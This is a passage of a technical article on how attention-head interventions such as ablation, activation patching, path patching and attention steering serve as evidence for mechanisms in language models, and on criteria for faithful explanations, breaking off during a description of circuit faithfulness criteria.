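# Faithfulness of attention-head interventions as evidence for mechanisms in language models

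## What does it mean to say that attention heads implement a behaviour?

Attention heads are small computing units inside transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. Each head copies information from earlier words in a text to the current one, and a model typically has hundreds or thousands of heads. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs, relies heavily on interventions on heads. A researcher switches a head off, or changes its activity, and records what happens to the model's answers. Researchers often conclude from such experiments that particular heads implement a behaviour. "Implement" can mean several different things, and whether the experiments support the conclusion depends on which one is meant.

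Questions about the order of two events are a convenient test case. Suppose a model answers "Is event A before event B?" correctly but is unreliable on "Is event A after event B?", although both answers depend on the same fact. Researchers find a few heads that affect the answer and see that some of them attend strongly to words such as "before" and "after". They adjust that attention while the model runs, and the answers improve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported roughly these results in *Temporal Token Matters* and took the improvement as strong evidence that they had found the mechanism behind temporal ordering.

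The improvement is evidence, but more than one mechanism could explain it. The heads might only carry the word "after" to the end of the question, while other parts of the model do the comparing. Or the extra attention might give the wording of the question more weight throughout the model. Some of a transformer's arithmetic explains why these possibilities are hard to tell apart and why anyone can intervene on a single head.

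### Inside a transformer

At each position in a text, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It first converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position and adds to as it computes its predictions.

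The stream passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel and is the only part that moves information between positions. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. Both parts add their output to the stream rather than overwriting it.

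After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. A convenient measure for a yes-or-no question is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. The model favours the correct answer when this difference is positive.

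### Where a head attends and what it copies

At each position, a head's weights determine two things: which positions the head draws on, and what it copies from them.

The choice of positions works by matching. From the vector $x_i$ at the current position $i$, the head computes a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. From the vector at every position $j$ up to and including the current one, it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The dot product of a query and a key gives a matching score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, positive numbers that sum to one:

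$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The copying uses different matrices. The head computes a value, $W_V x_j$, for each position, averages the values according to the attention weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, which returns it to the width of the residual stream. The head's output at position $i$ is therefore

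$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote attention in essentially this form in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* because it makes the separation clear. The queries and keys enter only through $A$, and the product $W_O W_V$ acts on each source vector in the same way regardless of how much attention that vector receives.

The separation sometimes causes errors. In very small models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", then raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition it attended from. It therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

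In event ordering, if a head attends to the word "after", we know which position it draws information from, but not what information it copies, which may not be the word itself. By the later layers, the vector at that position contains whatever the earlier layers have added, which may include information about event A, mentioned a few tokens before. Attention to a time word is therefore a reasonable basis for a hypothesis about time words, but it is also compatible with several other hypotheses.

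### Why researchers can single out one head

Software usually computes all the heads of a layer together. It stacks their results into one long vector and multiplies this by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can cut the matrix into blocks, one for each head, and that the product then becomes a plain sum:

$$\left[\,W_O^{1}\;\; W_O^{2}\;\; \cdots\,\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \cdots$$

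where $r^{1}$ is the attention-weighted average of values from the first head, and so on. Because the layers also add their outputs to the stream, the vector at the end of the model is the original token vector plus one term for every head and one for every MLP:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m$$

A researcher can delete a head's output, scale it up, or replace it with the same head's output from another prompt. The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so the logit difference splits into terms, including one for each head's direct contribution. For example, if the logit for "Yes" is 3.0 higher than the logit for "No", a single head might directly contribute 0.8 of that difference.

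The terms add up, but later terms depend on earlier ones. A head in layer 10 computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that already contains the output of layer 9. Removing the head that contributed 0.8 therefore changes the later terms too, so the lead may shrink by much more than 0.8, or hardly at all if later components compensate. Normalisation also makes the terms depend on one another, because transformers rescale the stream before each component receives it. Elhage and colleagues ignored this step and mostly studied models without MLPs. Barez and colleagues defend the additive picture as an approximation for full models, arguing that on a given input normalisation scales every term by roughly the same factor. Some newer models, including Llama 3, share keys and values among groups of heads. Their head outputs still add up, but changing a shared key or value affects several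 heads at once.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that a few heads implement the ordering of events could mean any of four things, each of which would let a researcher make different predictions.

| Claim | In the event-ordering case | What one could predict if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| The head matters | Switching the head off makes the answers worse | Answers to similar questions will also get worse with the head off |
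| The head gives control | Strengthening its attention to "after" improves the answers | The same adjustment will shift the answers to similar questions by a similar amount |
| The head performs a stated step | The head copies "before" or "after" to the end of the question, where later components use it | What the head will write for an untried wording such as "earlier than", and how the answer will change if its output comes from the opposite question |
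| The set of heads is the whole mechanism | These heads, and no others, do the work that is specific to ordering events | The model will still order events with the other heads held at neutral values, and will fail where these heads fail |

The claim that a head matters is the easiest to establish and the least informative. A model may need a head for nearly everything it writes, so removing the head damages event ordering along with the rest. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper about models' explanations of their own decisions, makes this point about components in general and distinguishes four properties that researchers tend to conflate: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". Information can be present in a component without the model's later steps ever using it, and perturbing a component can change an answer regardless of what the component represents.

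Controlling a behaviour through a head is different from showing that the head normally produces it. A head that is nearly inactive on event questions might still force a "Yes" if its output were multiplied by twenty, but this would reveal little about how the model answers without intervention. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such control. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a favourable review of these experiments, Kadem and Zheng (2026) regard successful manipulation of heads as validating the practical use of studying them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) hold that steering a model identifies a "control handle", and that calling the handle part of the model's own computation requires further evidence. These positions are compatible as long as successful control is not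 treated as an explanation of how the model normally works.

A role claim, the third row of the table, names an input, an operation and an output, which the first two rows do not, so it can be wrong in specific ways. "This head handles time" names none of these and is close to unfalsifiable. "This head copies the time word to the last position" is false if the head writes the same vector for "before" as for "after". *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) argues from attempts to move heads' outputs between prompts that even a head that passes several tests may not have the proposed role.

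The claim that a set of components is the whole mechanism concerns both the set and everything outside it. Researchers call such a set, together with the connections between its members, a circuit. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating "a circuit" as "the circuit", since an experiment on one set of components does not rule out another set that works equally well. An account made up only of heads also omits the MLPs. If the model has to retrieve the dates of two historical events before it can compare them, MLPs may well supply those dates, in which case the heads could be at most part of the mechanism.

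Published work blurs these distinctions fairly often. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not regard the underlying findings as unreliable. Their count depends on how you interpret verbs such as "encodes", so it suggests that the problem is common but doesn't reliably measure how common.

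### Induction heads: a role claim that makes predictions

The best-known claim about what attention heads do concerns copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and raises that token's logit. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head raises B's logit when A appears again. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot complete the sequence from word combinations it met in training.

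In small models, the induction head does this using a second head in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position just after it, so the vector at B also contains the information that A came before it. When A recurs, the induction head's query matches this information, so the head attends to B. Its value and output matrices then copy B into the prediction.

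If the heads follow a copying rule, they should also cause some mistakes. Olsson and colleagues compared models before and after the short period in training when induction heads form, using the opening of the first Harry Potter book as a sample text. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the text, but worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A copying rule should produce both changes, whereas a vaguer description of the heads would not have predicted the error. The comparison is only correlational, since other things may also change in a model during that period.

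A correct claim about a head's role may still leave open how the head performs that role and what else it does. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, find the right token in a different way, using the position of the earlier A. They also found a head in a larger model that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and, on ordinary text, matched words across English, French and German.

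Olsson and colleagues separately assessed how much of a model's behaviour the heads account for. They graded the evidence that induction heads contribute some of in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text, and the evidence that they contribute most of it. In small attention-only models, removing the heads eliminated almost all of the improvement, and the researchers rated the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. They had no removal experiments for large models and called their evidence there correlational.

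Later removal experiments give different results on different tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial token sequences, switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied twelve models on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains worked examples. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Some heads score highly on both measures. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact, removing induction heads from models above one billion parameters did about as much damage as removing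 random heads.

This evidence counts heavily against the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in larger models, but it doesn't refute their role in copying. Yin and Steinhardt also tested their larger models on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much prediction improves between the 50th and the 500th token. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads on that measure, the reverse of the few-shot result. Researchers had been calling both few-shot learning and this improvement in prediction "in-context learning".

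## How do researchers intervene on a head, and what does each intervention measure?

An intervention changes either what a head writes to the residual stream or where it attends. The researcher then compares the model's answers with and without the intervention. Any difference depends on both the head and what the researcher substituted for its normal activity.

### Ablation: removing what a head writes

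The simplest way to remove a head is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero. This deletes the head's term from the residual stream, provided the code does it before the output matrix mixes the heads together. Zero ablation measures how well the model performs when the head writes nothing. Most heads always write something in normal use, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant.

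Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy and suspected that this reliance was the cause. They were studying how GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, performs indirect object identification, the task of finishing a sentence that names two people and then mentions one of them again. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". Instead of zero ablation, they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant.

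Mean ablation therefore tests different things depending on which prompts are used to compute the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the task's own sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice. In event ordering, averaging a head's output over equal numbers of "before" and "after" questions removes the information about which word the question used, but keeps the information that the question was about order. Averaging over ordinary web text would remove both, and might do more damage for reasons unrelated to "before" and "after".

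Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, chosen at random. The replacement is something the head really produces, and the experiment measures whether the answer depends on the head having processed this particular prompt. However, the replacement may also introduce misleading information. If researchers insert a head's output from an "after" question into a "before" question, the model may answer the "after" question instead.

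Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of useful information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". Only deletion shows how much the model needs the head. To reduce spoofing, they replace the head's output with the constant vector that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

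Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Gradient descent finds a good approximation to $a^*$. The argument for using $a^*$ is that zeros, averages and randomly drawn outputs all carry no information about the current prompt, so substituting any of them deletes the same information. If one of them does more damage than $a^*$, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

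On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, most of the damage that the older methods measured came from the replacement. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. However, optimal ablation can miss part of what a head contributes, because $a^*$ can reproduce anything that the head writes on every prompt. A head that always signals "a name comes next" would look unimportant even if the model needs that signal.

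### Activation patching and the recovery score

Ablation damages the answer if the head carries anything the model needs, such as the prompt's language or subject. Activation patching is more specific because it uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the choice of prompts with "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates components that handle the landmark, while using the same sentence in Italian locates those that handle the language.

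The experiment takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves the head's output, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, and finally repeats the corrupted run with the saved output in place of the head's own. The recovery score expresses the result as a fraction of the distance between the first two runs:

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

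$LD$ is the logit difference, with the clean prompt's answer counted as correct in all three runs. Suppose the clean prompt is "Is event A before event B?", the answer is "Yes", and the logit difference is 3.0. Changing "before" to "after" brings it down to −1.0, so the model now prefers "No". If patching one head raises it to 2.0, then

$$R = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.0}{4.0} = 0.75$$

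A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. A head with a negative score pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) patched every head in three models that answer questions about images, using pairs of pictures in which two objects had swapped places. They kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both pictures, since otherwise there may be no correct behaviour to restore. In the language part of Gemma 3, which has 272 heads, scores ranged from −0.28 to 1.0. In InternVL 3.5, which has 1,152, they ranged only from −0.08 to 0.26.

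A patch can get a moderate score merely by disrupting the model. In the example above, a patch that left "Yes" and "No" with equal logits would raise the logit difference from −1.0 to 0 and score 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive and advise checking each answer's logit as well as the difference.

### Why restoring and destroying give different results

A researcher can also do the reverse, putting a head's corrupted output into a clean run to see whether the model still gives the correct answer. Researchers call this noising, and the restoring version denoising. Denoising tests whether a head's clean output is sufficient to bring the behaviour back when everything before and alongside it is corrupted, while noising tests whether that output is necessary when everything else is intact.

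Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show that these tests can give completely different results. In the example, heads A and B both feed a later component that produces the answer. The later component needs the right signal from both heads if they form an AND, but from only one of them if they form an OR.

| How the heads combine | Restore one head in a corrupted run | Destroy one head in a clean run |
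|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Nothing changes, because the other head is still wrong | The answer breaks |
| A OR B | The answer returns | Nothing changes, because the other head is still right |

A researcher who only restores heads would miss both heads in the AND, and one who only destroys them would miss both in the OR. In the AND case, each head holds half of the relevant information, but restoring either one has no effect. This is a reason to doubt the common view that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, interprets null results this way.

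A recovery score therefore also isn't a head's share of the total effect. Each head scores 0 in the AND case and 1 in the OR case, so the individual scores sum to 0 and 2, although the two heads together score 1 in both cases. Real models contain both arrangements. Two heads in sequence, where the later depends on the earlier, can behave like an AND, and a head with a backup behaves like an OR.

Successful restoration is also ambiguous when the component comes late in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back because its saved activation already reflects the information the early head copied, even though that head is essential in a normal run. A high score for a late head may therefore mean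 that the head computed the answer or that it passed on an answer that earlier components had computed.

### How the corruption and the metric change the result

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated several well-known patching experiments with different settings. They first compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". Earlier experiments with noise had suggested that a band of early-to-middle MLP layers was especially important for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The peak in the patching effect at these layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words, where it hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping words gave the sharper result.

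Indirect object identification suggests why. Several late heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy the name they attend to into the prediction. On clean prompts, their attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. Swapping the names reversed their roles but otherwise left this pattern intact. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise had disrupted how the heads work as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally direct the name movers' attention. Restoring the same heads gave a recovery score of 1.04 after swapping and 0.49 after noise.

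The results also depended on which words Zhang and Nanda corrupted. When they corrupted the second mention of the subject ("John" in "John gave a drink to"), their experiments missed most of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first mention and the correct answer instead, almost every version of the experiment found all three.

They also found that the choice of metric affects the result. With swapped words, patching the last token of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" had 4.33 times as much effect as patching its middle tokens when they measured the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times as much when they measured the logit difference. A researcher using probability would conclude that recall happens mainly at the last token, a conclusion that the logit difference supports much less strongly. Probability doesn't rise evenly with logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note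 that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the correct answer. After one of the corruptions, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. For this reason, one such head in GPT-2 small was detectable with logit difference but not with probability. Zhang and Nanda recommend, where possible, corrupting prompts by swapping words and measuring logit difference. Their evidence comes from restoring experiments in models of up to six billion parameters, and they did not test the destroying direction. Similar choices affect the scores researchers give whole circuits.

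### Path patching: which components a head affects

Ordinary patching changes the input of every later component. Suppose head A affects the answer and head B reads from A. A may work entirely through B, or it may affect the answer directly while B strengthens or weakens the effect. Ordinary patching can give the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by sending A's changed output only to a chosen receiver.

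Wang and colleagues used this to work backwards from the answer. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and let it reach the final logits directly or through MLPs, while the other heads kept their original outputs. A few heads in the last layers, including the name movers, had large effects. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four earlier heads that influence where the name movers attend. In event ordering, the same method could show whether a head that attends to "after" affects the answer directly or through a later head.

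Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to sets of paths. The researcher names the paths that should matter and feeds a different text through all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. They tested the standard account of induction heads, in which these heads depend on one earlier head and get all their other input directly from the tokens. The model had two attention layers and no MLPs, which should have suited this account well.

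The full account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's token-by-token loss. A score of 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do not matter, and 100% means that the loss stays the same on every example. The score rose to 48.6% when the induction heads could also receive information about the same tokens through other first-layer heads. The account describes real connections, but the heads also use several others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress that this kind of localisation identifies which parts matter but not what they compute.

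### Changing where a head attends

The interventions above all replace a head's output. Researchers can also leave the values alone and change the attention weights. In attention knockout, they set the matching score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so the attention weight becomes zero. This tests whether information has to travel directly from one position to the other at a given layer.

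In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention from the last position to earlier words in prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked it in every head across a window of layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), so their results concern layers rather than single heads. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced that probability by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers for these words came earlier. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject afterwards.

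If a knockout has no effect, the model may still have used the blocked word, because earlier layers may already have copied its information to another position that can influence the answer. A knockout that does damage is also ambiguous, because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining tokens. If a head gave 0.6 of its attention to "after", blocking that word multiplies every other weight by 2.5. Controls can help. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how a model chooses between named and described options, blocks each connection to test a specific question, such as whether the marker for an option reads that option's name. It compares the result with the effect of blocking other connections in the same layers.

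Attention modulation is a milder version in which the researcher multiplies the weight on chosen tokens and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one again. If a head gives "before" a weight of 0.10, the other tokens share 0.90. Tripling the weight on "before" makes it 0.30 and brings the total to 1.20. Dividing by 1.20 gives

$$\frac{3 \times 0.10}{3 \times 0.10 + 0.90} = \frac{0.30}{1.20} = 0.25$$

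and leaves 0.75 for everything else. The tripled weight ends up only two and a half times as large, and the head also receives less from every other word. An improvement could come from either change. The experiment measures how the model would answer if the head drew more on whatever is stored at "before". This is also the kind of adjustment behind the improved event ordering that Yang and colleagues reported.

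Much stronger settings are common. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) let users highlight part of a prompt and multiply the attention to everything else by 0.01. After renormalization, a weight of 0.10 on the highlighted text becomes about 0.92. The researchers choose heads by steering each one separately on training examples from several tasks and keeping those that do well on all of them. This is a sensible way to find heads that are useful for control, regardless of what those heads do in an ordinary run.

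### Adding a vector to a head's output

A researcher can also shift a head's output in a chosen direction. The direction usually comes from comparing examples, for instance by taking the head's average output when the answer is "left" and subtracting its average output when the answer is "right". Adding a multiple of this vector to the head's output tests whether the rest of the model responds to the direction, but not whether the head normally supplies that signal.

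The form of the push makes a difference here. Most methods add the same vector to every prompt. Stöhr and colleagues instead amplify what the head already carries:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \langle h - \mu,\, v\rangle\, v$$

where $\mu$ is the head's average output, $v$ is the direction with its length set to one, and $\alpha$ is the strength. Suppose the head's output lies 0.2 below average along $v$. Adding a fixed 0.3 would move it to 0.1 above average and reverse its signal. Amplification with $\alpha = 1$ would move it to 0.4 below and strengthen the signal. Amplification therefore tends to help only where the head already leans the right way. It raised accuracy by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points on average in the three models, which suggests that the chosen heads did carry useful information about position.

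Changing a head's output can alter the model's answer just by disturbing the model, so the natural control is an equally large change in a random direction. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) uses this control when scaling the part of a head's output that tracks temporal order. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) edited a model's knowledge of time-specific facts by adjusting the values of certain heads.

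### Activations the model never produces by itself

An experiment on a head supports a claim about normal behaviour only if the rest of the model responds to the altered activation as it would in normal use. Setting an activation to zero, adding noise to it or shifting it by a large amount can produce values that never otherwise occur in the model, and training gives no reason to expect the model to respond to those values in its usual way.

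In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network in which this leads to a wrong conclusion. The network has four inputs and three hidden units, and it outputs class A when the units' total activity is positive. Natural class A examples activate the first or second unit, and natural class B examples activate none. The third unit is active only when the first two inputs together exceed the last two, which never happens in natural examples.

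Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class B input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The network now answers A, as a researcher looking for the "class A direction" would hope. However, all of the activity comes from the third unit, since $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$, and the network otherwise never uses this route.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily an intervention can succeed through a pathway that a language model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four models, with up to seven billion parameters, and these pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. They intervened on the residual stream rather than on single heads. Methods that use training to search for an effective direction were especially prone to succeeding through the planted pathways. On a task about choosing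 "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of such a method's successes depended mainly on a planted pathway, except when the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range.

Planted pathways show what could go wrong but not how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds relied heavily on later neurons working outside their normal range, and copying a whole activation from another prompt never did. With one restricted search method, however, about 30% of successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B showed this pattern. The check caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which single neurons left their normal range, but it missed nearly all of those in which only the combination of neurons was unusual, catching at most 2.6%.

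For work on heads, these results favour copying a real output between closely matched prompts over using zeros, noise or large multipliers. They also suggest that checking whether an altered activation looks normal is a poor safeguard. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen got better results by keeping later neurons within their range in ordinary runs and measuring how much of the effect disappeared.

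## What makes an explanation of a model's behaviour faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model actually produces the behaviour. Interventions provide evidence about this, but researchers also need a standard for judging whether an explanation fits the evidence. They use several standards, and an explanation can meet one while failing another. Some of the earliest came from a debate about attention maps, which highlight the words of a text according to the model's attention weights.

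### The dispute over attention maps

Many researchers used to read attention maps as explanations. If a classifier rated a film review as positive and attended mostly to "brilliant", they took that word to be the reason for the rating. Jain and Wallace disputed this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), mainly with evidence from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with a single attention layer before the output. For each text, they kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights easily. They argued that if the network would have given the same rating while attending to "and", its attention to "brilliant" does not reliably explain the rating.

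Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the network would never have computed Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. Its attention layer was trained together with the other layers, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the weights from outside, separately for every text. Film reviews in their data averaged 179 words, and many different weightings of that many words can produce the same single score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't refute the first, since attention might be *an* explanation without being the only one.

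Their experiments partly supported each side. When they forced the attention weights to be equal for all words, performance barely fell on three of six datasets. On one set of news articles it went from 0.964 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect. Attention weights can't explain much about a classifier that does nearly as well without them, so they set aside two of the three datasets, both made up of news texts, and kept the third as a borderline case. For the remaining four datasets, they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights were also clearly better on two of the other three datasets, so they contained information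 about which words mattered.

These networks had one attention layer close to the output, so the results don't carry over directly to transformers with hundreds of heads. Attention maps can be uninformative in those transformers too. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions not to use a particular word, measured how much attention went to the words "Do not". In the conditions where most failures occurred, those words received an average share of 0.006 whether the model obeyed or failed. The forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Averages over all heads could hide a few heads that differ, but average attention doesn't explain why the model sometimes disobeys.

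### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers were mixing up two qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. The explanation "This head attends to 'after', so it handles the order of events" is plausible to English speakers because they would use the word "after" to work out the order themselves, but the model may work it out differently.

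An explanation's usefulness is poor evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against scoring faithfulness by human judgement or by the correct answers, since a faithful method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

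Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness relied on three assumptions, which they did not endorse. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Two programs that add a list of numbers from opposite ends are a counterexample. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently, which is false whenever two parts matter only in combination. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expected that critics could always find an input on which a given explanation fails. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input, instead of declaring a method faithful or unfaithful.

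### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two widely used measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the words that support each answer. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the measures to them and to earlier work by Yu and colleagues. The explanation here is a set of words $r$ taken from a text $x$, and $m(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer:

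$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90. If that probability falls to 0.30 without the chosen words, comprehensiveness is 0.60, so the words had a large influence. If the model still gives 0.85 when it receives only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because sufficiency measures how far the probability drops when the model receives only the chosen words.

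One explanation can be more plausible than another but less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's predictions on many altered versions of a text. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for randomly ranked words. This drop, called comprehensiveness, was larger for LIME in all seven datasets, although attention agreed better with people in five of them.

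Both measures have weaknesses that also affect experiments on heads. A text with words missing may be unlike anything in training, so the model's confidence might fall because the text is strange. If a review contains two equally negative sentences, removing one may change little, and comprehensiveness will understate the removed sentence's influence. The measures also cover only which words matter, whereas an explanation in terms of heads describes how the model processes those words.

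### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues developed criteria for circuits during their study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where a sentence names Mary and John, breaks off at "John gave a drink to", and should end with "Mary". They proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

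| Class | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send a similar signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the text and turn the name movers away from "John" |
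| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are off |

Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain positions in the sentence. The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" when every head outside the circuit $C$ is mean-ablated, and let $F(M)$ be the same average for the full model. The first criterion is faithfulness in a narrow sense, which requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

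$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

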